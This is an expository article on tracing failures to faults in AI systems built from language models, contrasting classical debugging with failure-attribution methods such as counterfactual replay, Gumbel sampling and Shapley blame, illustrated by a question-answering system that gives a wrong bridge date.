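# Debugging AI Systems Built from Learned Components: How Far Failures Can Be Traced to a Fault

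## How faults are traced in ordinary software, and what learned components change

Debugging means finding out why a computer program went wrong and fixing it. For most of the history of software, programmers have expected to find a mistake in the code by working backwards from the bad result, and to get rid of the bad result by correcting the mistake. Many systems now contain parts that no programmer wrote line by line. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, gets its behaviour from training on very large amounts of text. Developers connect such models to one another, to search tools and to ordinary code to answer questions, write software or handle loan applications. When one of these systems gives a wrong answer, there may be no mistaken line to find. Some researchers conclude that the old way of tracing failures no longer works for these systems, while others think that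 developers mostly lack good records and tools.

A *failure* is a wrong or unacceptable outcome of the whole system. A *fault* is a defect that leads to a failure and that a developer could correct, such as a wrong line of code. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places the *error* between the two, as a wrong state inside the running system that may or may not reach the outside. It defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so even in conventional engineering someone has to judge what counts as the fault.

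*On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) gives the example of a function that sorts fractions into ascending order, keeping the numerators and denominators in two separate lists. The fault is that when the function finds two fractions in the wrong order, it swaps their numerators but not their denominators. Given 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4, it returns 1/1, 2/2, 4/3, 3/4, which is a failure. Given 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, it also goes wrong partway through, but later swaps undo the damage and it returns a correctly sorted list, so a faulty program can pass a test.

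### Tracing a failure back to a fault

The classical routine is to reproduce the failure, isolate its cause, correct it and retest. Reproducing a failure means finding inputs and conditions that reliably trigger it. One list of four fractions is enough to do this for the sorting function. Reproducing a crash that a customer reports by email can take days, because the developer has to guess which of the customer's actions, files and settings mattered.

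Isolating the cause of a failure is the longest part of debugging. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, describes a failure as the end of a chain. The program executes the faulty code, some value in its memory becomes wrong, the wrong value spreads to others, and eventually a user notices. The developer works back along the chain to the point where the program's state first became incorrect. In Zeller's example, a single snapshot of the state of the GNU C compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, contains 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, and a run passes through millions or billions of such snapshots.

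Zeller also defines a "cause" precisely as the smallest difference between the run that failed and the closest possible run that did not. The word "closest" rules out uninformative comparisons, such as with a world without electricity, where the failure would not have occurred either. Reading the code, watching one run and comparing many runs can all suggest possible causes, but to confirm one, the developer has to change it and run the program again. Programmers can do this as often as necessary, unlike someone asking whether a different ballot paper would have changed the result of the 2000 US presidential election.

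Correcting and retesting a program is part of the diagnosis, because an edit that removes the failure also confirms the explanation for it. Developers then run their other tests, since the edit may leave related failures in place or introduce new ones.

All this depends on the two runs being alike except for the edit. Zeller writes, "Without determinism, there is no way to prove causality." This holds for the simple kind of proof programmers are used to, which compares one failing run with one changed run, but it is too strong as a general statement. Medical trials establish causes by comparing rates across groups, even though no two patients are alike.

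### Automating the search

A computer can do much of the searching for a failure's cause because it can rerun a program automatically on altered inputs. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* sets out in full one way to do this, *delta debugging*, which shrinks a failing input to the part needed to produce the failure. It requires an input that causes the failure and an automatic test that detects it. The algorithm cuts the input in half and runs the program on each half. If one half still produces the failure, the algorithm keeps that half and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone, then the whole input minus each piece, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. The result may not be the smallest possible failing input, because finding that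 one could mean testing every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added element.

In Zeller's main case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed when a user printed a certain page. The algorithm reduced 896 lines of page source to the one line that caused the crash, and 95 recorded user actions to 3. The reduction took 139 automatic test runs, or 35 minutes on a PC of the period. Each step relied on the outcome of a single run. If the browser had crashed only some of the time, a run that passed by chance could have made an irrelevant piece look necessary, and a crash with another cause could have led the algorithm to discard a piece that mattered.

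Delta debugging in this form narrows down the input. Another family of methods, called *spectrum-based fault localization*, identifies suspect lines of code. A tool records which lines each test executes, a record called the "spectrum", and ranks the lines by how well their execution matches the pattern of passes and failures. A line that runs in every failing test and in no passing test ranks highest, so a developer should look there first.

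Several formulas can do the ranking. One of the most common is the Ochiai score, which software engineers took over from molecular biology and which *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) still counts among the usual choices:

Ochiai score of a line = (failing runs that execute the line) ÷ √(all failing runs × all runs that execute the line)

The score runs from 0, for a line that no failing test executes, to 1, for a line that all of the failing tests execute and none of the passing tests do. Suppose a developer has ten tests, two of which fail.

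| Part of the program | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A line that runs only in the failing tests | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 2 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 1.0 |
| A line that also runs in most passing tests | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 2 ÷ √(2 × 8) = 0.5 |
| A call to a language model, made in every test | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 2 ÷ √(2 × 10) ≈ 0.45 |

The 0.45 in the last row is what any part of the program gets if it runs in all ten tests, including the opening line. The model may have returned nonsense in the two failing tests and sensible text in the other eight, or sensible text all ten times. The score is the same, because the spectrum contains the fact that the call took place and nothing about what came back. So the method yields no information about the one part of the program whose behaviour varies most. (Researchers have since adapted spectrum methods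 to language models by recording other kinds of event.)

On conventional code the method is useful but imprecise. Abreu and colleagues tried it on 120 faulty versions of seven small programs. With the Ochiai score, a developer going down the ranking would have had to inspect about 20% of the code on average before reaching the fault. In the fraction-sorting function, over six test inputs, the block with the bad swap scored highest, at 0.58, and the block that ran on every input scored lowest, at about 0.4. The scores can also be misleading because many tests stop at the first check that fails, so code that would have run afterwards isn't recorded. If no other test reaches that code, it scores 0 even when it contains a fault.

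In that experiment, the researchers had a correct version of every program, so they could tell for certain whether each run had passed. They also excluded versions in which the fault was spread over several sites.

### A system built from learned components

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a small system that answers questions from a local history archive might have three. The retriever returns the passages from the archive that best match the question. The writer, a language model, composes an answer from those passages. The checker, another language model, compares the answer with the passages and either approves it or sends it back.

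A user asks when the town's bridge opened, and the system replies "1931". The right answer is 1968. The developer opens the *trace*, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in that run. Each *step* is one action by one component. The retriever returned two passages about the present bridge and one about an older bridge on the same spot, which opened in 1931. The writer used the older bridge's date. The checker passed the draft because 1931 appears in the passages.

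If the writer can also choose to run another search before drafting, it is an *agent*, a language model that works in steps, choosing actions and using tools. A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents, usually in different roles, that work on one task by passing messages. Each model runs inside a *harness*, the ordinary code and prompts that control what the model receives and what happens to its output. Here the harness sets the number of passages to three, supplies the checker's instructions and determines what happens after a rejection.

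The harness can have ordinary software faults. Suppose its code cut off every passage after 500 characters, and the 1968 date came later than that in both passages about the present bridge. The developer could then find the line and change the limit, however many language models the system used. The trace above is a harder case because the harness did what its programmer intended. *Failure attribution* means naming the component and the step responsible for a failed run. That trace has three candidates, since a better search, a more careful draft or a stricter check would each have prevented the wrong answer.

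### Four things that tracing relies on

Four properties of ordinary programs make the classical routine effective. A system can lose any one of them and keep the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

The most familiar assumption is that the same input gives the same run. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and its output can vary for other reasons too. Given the same question and the same three passages again, the writer may well produce 1968. Running a probabilistic system again to draw new outputs is called *resampling*, and it can make a failure disappear with nothing repaired. If the developer adds "watch for older bridges" to the writer's prompt, tries the question again and gets 1968, the new sentence may have helped, or the second draw may have been right by chance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes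 the same difficulty in testing, where a test can pass and then fail with no change to the system, and developers may be unable to tell a real defect from an accident of sampling or a condition in the environment.

Tracing also needs a specification, a statement of what a part should do with any given input. To find where a correct state became incorrect, developers must be able to tell the two apart. Without a formal specification, as Zeller puts it, "there are no errors, only surprises". *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares learned components with tax software. One wrong tax return is a bug, and nobody would accept a program that got 98% of returns right. With a learned component, developers expect some wrong outputs, and they often chose machine learning precisely because nobody could write the rules down. They measure how often the component is right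 over many examples, and that rate does not show that any particular mistake is a defect. In the bridge example, the final answer is plainly wrong, but it is much less clear what the retriever should have done, because a passage about the old bridge is relevant to many questions about the bridge.

The next property is that a behaviour sits in one place that a developer can edit. The bad swap in the sorting function takes up a few lines, and a programmer can correct it without touching anything else. If the writer tends to accept dates from the wrong passage, that tendency has no single location. It results from the combined effect of a very large number of numerical settings adjusted in training, and everything else the model does depends on the same settings. The developer can reword the prompt, train the model further or add a rule to the harness, and any of these may stop the wrong date.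 But none of them edits the behaviour directly, and the first two can change answers to questions unrelated to bridges.

Finally, tracing depends on being able to judge each component separately. Kästner and colleagues imagine tax software with three modules, for income, deductions and the printed return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the deductions module is not at fault, because it processed its input correctly. They contrast this with a three-part image-captioning system that labelled a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model had built an odd sentence around the word, though it ranked that sentence only 108th out of 500. The ranking component then chose it. No component worked perfectly, and none made up for the others' mistakes. When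 the effect of fixing one component depends on the state of another, the two are *entangled*. For example, a retriever that returns a few misleading passages may be adequate when the model writing the answer disregards them, but cause errors when the model relies on them.

Assigning each component's duties in advance makes it possible again to say which one is at fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for a collection of failed agent runs in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They place responsibility at the earliest step where the failure became inevitable, and if a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they name that component. Under this rule, the checker is responsible for the 1931 answer if its job included catching a date for the wrong bridge. The rule is reasonable, and different people can apply it to the same trace, but it doesn't settle whether the developer's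 time would be better spent on the retriever.

These properties are independent. A program that shuffles a pack of cards can give a different order each time it runs, yet it has a clear specification (each card appears exactly once) and code that anyone can edit. If a developer removed every source of randomness from the writer, it would produce 1931 on every attempt. The failure would be easy to reproduce, but the developer would have no better idea of what to edit.

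### Ordinary software is less tidy than the contrast suggests

Traditional software does not always give the same output for the same input, although Huo and colleagues open their account of agents by calling it deterministic. Suppose two parts of a banking program each add 10 to the same balance of 100. If they read the balance at the same moment, each computes and writes 110, and one deposit is lost. The failure depends on timing that may occur once in a million transactions, and even adding a line of logging can shift the timing enough to hide it.

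Even in ordinary software, a failure may not be reliably repeatable, and it may have more than one cause. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if developers can reliably trigger it and "elusive" if they cannot. They write that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because only rare combinations of internal state, external requests, load or timing trigger them. They add that a system failure often turns out to come from several faults present together.

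The other properties are also weaker in practice than in theory. Most specifications are informal and many do not exist, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge, though they think engineers can usually write one when a dispute calls for it. Parts that work correctly alone can still fail when combined. Kästner and colleagues give the example of two add-ons for blogging software, one that replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it corrupts the weather code. A repair is also not always confined to a single place. Zeller notes that the best repair sometimes means rewriting other parts of a program, or all of it, and that when a library misbehaves and its owners will not change it, programmers work around it in their own code.

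Kästner and colleagues conclude that the problems of learned components "are not fundamentally new". The difference is one of degree, but it is considerable. The lost deposit is hard to catch, but once someone has caught it, they can identify the rule the program broke and prevent a recurrence with a few lines of code. In the bridge example, the variation is part of normal operation, nobody has written down what two of the three components should have done, and the problem isn't confined to a few lines.

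### Lost, or only harder to recover

The claim that failures can no longer be traced starts from that combination. Chen and colleagues observe that established methods for locating faults assume discrete states, traceable executions and largely deterministic components, and that multi-agent systems built on language models fundamentally challenge these assumptions. Agents communicate in ordinary prose, which is ambiguous, and a run can be long. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault, while an agent can continue and confidently give a wrong answer. The strong version of the claim is that many failures have no underlying defect that someone could correct, so even a better search would not find one.

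The opposing claim is that much of the trouble comes from poor engineering and can be fixed by better engineering. Its supporters include the same researchers who describe the difficulty. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier tests of failure attribution made the task artificially hard by supplying each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Huo and colleagues want developers to record every run in full, test intermediate steps as well as final answers, and judge a system on repeated runs instead of one. Kästner and colleagues draw on decades of experience with interacting software features to recommend isolating components where possible and deciding beforehand what the system should do when their outputs conflict.

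The trace for the bridge question is already complete. It contains the three passages, the draft and the checker's verdict, but it does not show which of them led to the wrong date. To find out, the developer needs *replay*, which re-creates a recorded run up to a chosen step by feeding back the recorded outputs, followed by an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one component or step to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the developer replays the run up to the writer's step twenty times, ten with the old-bridge passage and ten without it, and gets the wrong date eight times with the passage and once without. This is good statistical evidence that the passage is a cause of the error. Whether this cause is also a fault depends on whether the developer ought to change anything about a retriever that found a true and relevant passage.

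## Formal analysis: what it means for one component to have caused a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for choosing the step responsible for a failed run, and many later studies adopted it. Under this rule, a mistake is a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failed run into a success, and the earliest decisive error is the responsible step. Chen and colleagues, as described above, choose the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, and hold a checker responsible if it missed a mistake it was meant to catch.

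These two rules can give different answers for the same run. In the bridge example, suppose the retriever was wrong to return the passage about the older bridge. Under the first-mistake rule, the retriever is responsible, because a better search would have led to the right date. Under the inevitability rule, the checker is responsible, because it could still have sent the draft back until it approved the draft.

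Both rules also take the outcome of the rest of the run as given. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after the corrected one change as needed "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, however harmless it was, because correcting it and everything after it produces a flawless run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead correct one action and let the later steps unfold. This is closer to what a developer can do, but a language model may produce different later steps each time, and the definition allows only "success" or "failure", so it can't represent a correction that works seven times in ten. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) addresses part of this problem by accepting a repair only if the run still succeeds on re-execution.

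The inevitability rule has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' formal version requires every feasible continuation to fail. But a model that samples its words gives at least a tiny probability to a very wide range of texts, so strictly speaking, almost no failure is inevitable until the system has returned its answer.

### Responsibility as a loss of probability

The obvious fix for both rules is to replace "would succeed" with a probability of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a run at a given step as the chance that the same agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left. They estimate this chance by restarting the agent from that step many times and measuring how often it succeeds.

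V(t) = probability of success, given everything that happened up to and including step t

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the probability of success starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at 0, so the drops across all steps add up to the starting value. Dividing a step's drop by the starting value gives that step's share of the loss. A negative drop means that the run partly recovered at that step.

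The table applies this to the bridge question, with invented figures.

| Point in the run | Chance of success from here | Drop | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.80 | | |
| Retriever returns the old-bridge passage | 0.50 | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| Writer uses the date from that passage | 0.20 | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| Checker approves the draft | 0 | 0.20 | 25% |

If the responsible step is the one with the largest drop, the retriever and the writer tie, while the other two rules give the retriever and the checker. The inevitability rule now needs a threshold. Shen and colleagues treat a run as lost once they are statistically confident that its chance of success is below 0.15 and stays there. In the example, the checker is still responsible at that threshold, but at 0.25 the writer would be.

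The drop compares what a component did with what it usually does. Suppose the checker approved every draft. The chance of success would already be 0 after the writer's step, so the approval would cause no drop. A useless checker would therefore get none of the blame, while one that catches a fifth of the mistakes gets a quarter of it. Chen and colleagues' clause about the checker's job avoids this result, but it relies on a judgement about what the checker ought to do, which measuring probabilities can't provide.

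Evaluating a repair requires a different comparison, between what the component did and what it should have done. Suppose the retriever returns the old-bridge passage in a quarter of all runs, and the system succeeds 90% of the time when it doesn't. (This fits the table, since 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.) Correcting the retriever in the failed run would raise the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. Suppose also that the passage, when returned, misleads the writer half the time, and that the system succeeds in 20% of the runs where it does and 80% of those where it doesn't. Correcting the writer in the failed run would then raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.80, a gain of 0.60. Correcting the writer would therefore help more in this run, but correcting the retriever would help more over all future runs. A retriever that never returned the passage would bring the success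 rate to 90%, while a writer that was never misled by it would bring the rate to 87.5%.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, measures a related quantity. His tool keeps the run up to a step, redraws that step from the same model, lets the agent continue, and counts how often the failure goes away. This means every later step is redrawn too. In the example, redrawing the retriever's step gives success 80% of the time, the writer's 50% and the checker's 20%. A harmless step before the retriever, such as tidying up the question's spelling, would also show 80%, only because the steps after it are redrawn. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, which here is the checker's. With only ten reruns, though, there is an 11% chance that none succeeds after the checker's step is redrawn, and the rule would then pick the writer's. Subtracting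 the next step's figure from each step's own gives Shen and colleagues' drops, and the harmless step correctly gets 0.

These calculations assume that the agent had some chance of success at the start. Shen and colleagues exclude tasks on which the agent succeeds at most one time in eight, because a run that was hopeless from the start has no step at which it went wrong. Of the 47 failed coding runs they analysed, only 17 lost half or more of their chance of success at a single step. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps, so a rule that picks out one step misses most of the decline.

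### Holding the random draws fixed

Probabilities of this kind describe what tends to happen from a given point. A developer may instead want to know whether, in this particular run and with the same random draws, the writer would have produced 1968 if the old-bridge passage had been missing. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) draws this distinction between a counterfactual, which concerns one observed text, and an intervention, which means changing the system and observing what it produces afterwards.

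To answer the counterfactual question, the developer has to change the passage while keeping the randomness the same. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to do this. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler then picks one at random. In the paper's method, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is still picked with exactly the probability the model computed. To generate the counterfactual, the developer changes the input, lets the model recompute the probabilities, and reuses the same random numbers.

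In replays of the bridge example, the writer gave the wrong date eight times in ten with the passage and once in ten without it. We can treat each date as one token and suppose that the random numbers in the failed run were 0.1 for "1931" and 0.9 for "1968".

| Token | Total with the passage | Total without the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1931 | ln 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.12 | ln 0.1 + 0.1 = −2.20 |
| 1968 | ln 0.2 + 0.9 = −0.71 | ln 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.79 |

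In this run, "1931" wins with the passage and "1968" wins without it, so the passage changed the outcome. If the random number for "1931" had been 4, "1931" would have won both times, and removing the passage would not have helped.

Reusing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random sequence, isn't enough. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the edited input can contain a different number of tokens, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions. They instead store the state of the random number generator at every token, which requires control over the sampler during the original run. If nobody stored the state, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation* can infer random numbers consistent with the observed text.

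The answer also depends on how the sampler works inside. Samplers that produce every token with the same probability can still differ in what would have happened in a given run. In the bridge example the difference is small. Between 87.5% and 100% of the wrong dates produced with the passage would have been right without it, whatever the sampler. But if removing the passage only cut the error rate from 80% to 50%, the possible range would be 37.5% to 62.5%, and no number of reruns could narrow it. With two tokens, the Gumbel method always gives the low end of the range, because it is designed to favour keeping the original token. This preference is a reasonable convention, but reruns can't show that it is correct. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses the same method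 for teams of decision-making agents and warns that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

Fixing the random draws also removes noise from the comparison. In a simulated wildfire, *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares replays with and without an agent's firefighting action. When the two replays used independent random draws for the fire, the variance of the estimated effect was 934 times larger than with shared draws. Of the individual estimates, 46.9% were negative with independent draws and none were with shared draws. Shah leaves doing the same for language-model agents to later work, because random draws are hard to match up once two conversations have diverged.

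In a team, an action often affects the outcome through what other agents do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an effect that passes through a chosen group of agents, and proves that this part cannot in general be calculated from the probabilities, even when they are known perfectly. It can be measured under an extra assumption about how random noise influences each agent's choices. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) builds on this to divide an action's total effect among the agents that acted after it and the changes it made to their environment.

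### When two errors combine

The definition of a decisive error is a version of the *but-for test* used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test works badly when there is more than one cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If the fire needed both, each passes the test, because removing either would have prevented the fire. But if either was enough, neither passes, because the other would still have burned the forest down.

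Both patterns occur in systems with several components. A wrong draft and a careless approval are jointly sufficient for the user to get a wrong answer, but neither is sufficient alone. If a user asks for the opening dates of two bridges and two agents each get a different date wrong, either error is sufficient to make the answer wrong. Correcting only one leaves the run a failure, so if the later steps stay as they were, the run has no decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This helps if an answer with one right date earns partial credit. If the answer can only pass or fail, correcting either error alone doesn't reduce the failure.

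Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a more general test for *actual causation*, the causation of one particular event. They describe the situation as a set of variables linked by equations. To test a suspected cause, they change it while holding some of the other variables at chosen values, and see whether the outcome changes. Within limits, their earlier definitions, from 2001 and 2005, let those other variables be held at values that did not occur. Each wrong date then counts as a cause, because it would have made the difference if the other date had been right.

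Halpern's 2015 version allows the other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. Changing either wrong date alone does not pass this test, but changing both does, so the pair is the cause and each error is "part of a cause". A repairer can use this result to see that both dates need correcting. The wrong draft and the careless approval each count as a full cause, so the repairer learns that correcting either would have been enough.

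Freezing variables also handles cases with backups. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, a writer that produced the wrong date is a cause of the wrong answer even if a backup writer would have made the same mistake.

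Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the forest burned (from the match alone, the lightning alone or both) turns each "part of a cause" into a full cause. Similarly, a developer who records more detail may get a different list of causes for the same run. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about.

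Holding an agent's action fixed can also mislead when that action was a response to another agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. Holding a checker's reply fixed while changing the draft it was replying to has the same defect, because it tests a conversation that the agents would not have had. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition with two extra conditions, one of which excludes cases like this. In most of their simulations of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions, Halpern's definition violated that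 condition for two or more actions. Correcting for both conditions changed the players' responsibility by at most 50% in total under one way of computing it and at most 112% under another.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) arrives at twelve formal definitions. Most of this work assumes that the equations are deterministic, as *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, has since defined actual causation for models in which the same inputs can lead to different results.

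### Dividing the blame

Instead of naming a cause, a developer can divide a failure among the components. The usual method comes from the theory of cooperative games, which uses the *Shapley value* to share out a joint gain among the players who produced it. Imagine fixing the components one at a time, in some order, and noting how much quality changes with each fix. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n components, with v(S) as the change in quality from fixing exactly the components in the set S:

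Shapley value of i = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

Suppose a system has two entangled components, A and B. Fixing A alone lowers a quality score by 0.10, fixing B alone leaves it unchanged, and fixing both raises it by 0.40. A could be a retriever that returns longer and better passages once fixed, and B could be a writer that can use those passages only after it is fixed too.

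| Order of repair | Change when A is fixed | Change when B is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| B, then A | +0.40 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.15 | +0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.40, the gain from fixing both. B contributes somewhat more than A when averaged over the two orders, but a developer can't tell from these values what any actual repair would do. Fixing B alone gains nothing, despite its value of 0.25, and fixing A alone makes the system worse. Two unrelated components worth 0.15 and 0.25 on their own would have the same Shapley values, yet the developer could safely fix either one first. To choose a repair, the developer needs the three measurements used in the calculation, which can't be recovered from the Shapley values.

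Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for an outcome among the steps in a run. In a synthetic test with a known answer, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, close to the exact figure of 0.91. Examining each of the two steps while the other stays wrong makes each look fully responsible, which counts the same failure twice. The number of sets of steps doubles with each added step, reaching over a million for twenty steps, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

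The strongest argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem, which Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) restate for teams of agents in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. The Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions: the blame adds up to the team's whole shortfall, agents that contribute equally get equal blame, and an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those contributions rise. Another condition seems just as reasonable, that an agent should not get more blame for switching to behaviour that makes the team do better. They prove that no method can satisfy this condition while also distributing all the blame, treating equal contributors equally, and giving no blame to agents that contribute nothing to the shortfall.

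The Shapley value breaks that condition. Suppose a retriever can return short or long passages, and a developer can tune the writer for either length.

| | Writer tuned for long passages | Writer tuned for short passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever returns short passages | 0 | 0.1 |
| Retriever returns long passages | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The retriever returns short passages and the writer expects long ones, so the system scores 0. The retriever gets 0.95 of the blame, because changing it alone would raise the score to 1.0, and the writer gets 0.05. If the developer then adapts the writer to short passages, the score rises to 0.1, but the writer's blame also rises, to 0.45, because reaching 1.0 now requires changing both components. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative that meets a weaker form of the condition but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned.

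Their framework also assumes that any agents being corrected switch to the best behaviour available given what the others do, so correcting an agent can never make the team worse. A developer who repairs A in the earlier example has no such guarantee, and a method that makes this assumption would hide the −0.10, which is the most important fact about that repair.

### Failure without a faulty part

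Some failures involve no fault to divide among components, because every component is as reliable as its developers intended. Suppose an agent's task takes fifty independent steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, as intended. The chance of completing the task is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so roughly two runs in five fail.

A failed run of this kind can still have an obvious responsible step. If step 30 goes wrong, the chance of success falls from 0.81 to 0 there, and it is the responsible step under all three rules. But when the developer runs step 30 again, it works 99 times in 100, so the step caused the failure without being faulty. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) classifies many agent failures this way because the same model often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on another. It calls these reliability failures, which come from an unlucky draw, as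 opposed to capability failures, where the model cannot do the task.

The 60% figure depends on the steps being independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 1/4, but the chance that both succeed is 1/2 if they always succeed together and 0 if one succeeds only when the other fails. For fifty steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 99%, if they always fail together. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get many later steps wrong for the same reason, and in that case there may well be something specific to correct.

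Even when no step is faulty, the developer can still improve the system. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% would bring the success rate to about 95%. Alternatively, adding checks that catch and repair half of the errors would bring it to about 78%. The design could fairly be called faulty because it strings together fifty steps with no checks, but the evidence for that fault comes from the success rate over many runs, and studying step 30 of one failed run would not reveal it.

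### Whether the definition has to be unique

Looking for a responsible step may still be useful even if reasonable definitions of causation give different answers for the same run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid attributions, and that this is why experts disagree. Halpern, writing about causation in general, knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and says that "the best we can hope to do is to show that it is useful". Conventional debugging doesn't depend on finding a unique cause either. Programmers can often prevent a crash with any of several edits, and they choose one based on effort and safety.

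The most useful definition depends on what it will be used for. A program that decides when to abandon a run and start again must detect when continuing has become worse than a fresh start. In the bridge example, if there is time for a full new attempt, that point comes right after the retriever's step, when the current run has a 0.50 chance of success and a new run would have 0.80. Shen and colleagues define a restart point this way, without deciding which component made the mistake. A manager deciding which team should answer for a failure needs something like Chen and colleagues' rule about duties. A developer choosing what to repair needs to know how each repair would change the success rate on future runs. In the example, this favours repairing the retriever, even though the writer was the better place to rescue the run that failed.

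A developer can also test usefulness for repair by making the change and measuring the success rate again. This takes more work than rerunning a failing test in ordinary software. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards.

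## Measurements of whether the same run can be repeated

Testing a repair can take hundreds of runs because the results vary. If developers could remove this variation, they could go back to comparing one failing run with one changed run. Whether they can remove it depends on where it comes from. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) groups the sources of variation by the part of the system where they arise. The table applies a version of this scheme to the system that answers questions from a history archive.

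| Source of variation | Example in the archive system | How to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling of tokens | The writer draws "1931" on one run and "1968" on the next | Always take the most probable token, or fix the random numbers |
| Rounding in the model's arithmetic | A different type of chip slightly changes the probability of each date | Use identical hardware and software, or more precise numbers |
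| Sharing a server | Other people's requests change how the server adds up its numbers | Add the numbers in the same order however busy the server is |
| Model updates | The provider replaces the model but keeps its name | Run a fixed copy of the model |
| Tools and websites | Someone adds a page about the bridge to the archive overnight | Save the search results and reuse them |

Sampling is the source of variation between runs that developers can control most easily. At a *temperature* of 0, a common setting, a model always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same input gives the same output.

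Changes outside the developer's system are harder to control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers may replace a model without notice. OpenAI returns a "fingerprint" with its responses to help developers notice such changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" results for repeated requests. Tools and websites vary too. Hydari and Iqbal count the order database, the clock and the support queue as part of a customer-support agent's situation when it decides on a refund. Fixing the random numbers does not stop these from changing.

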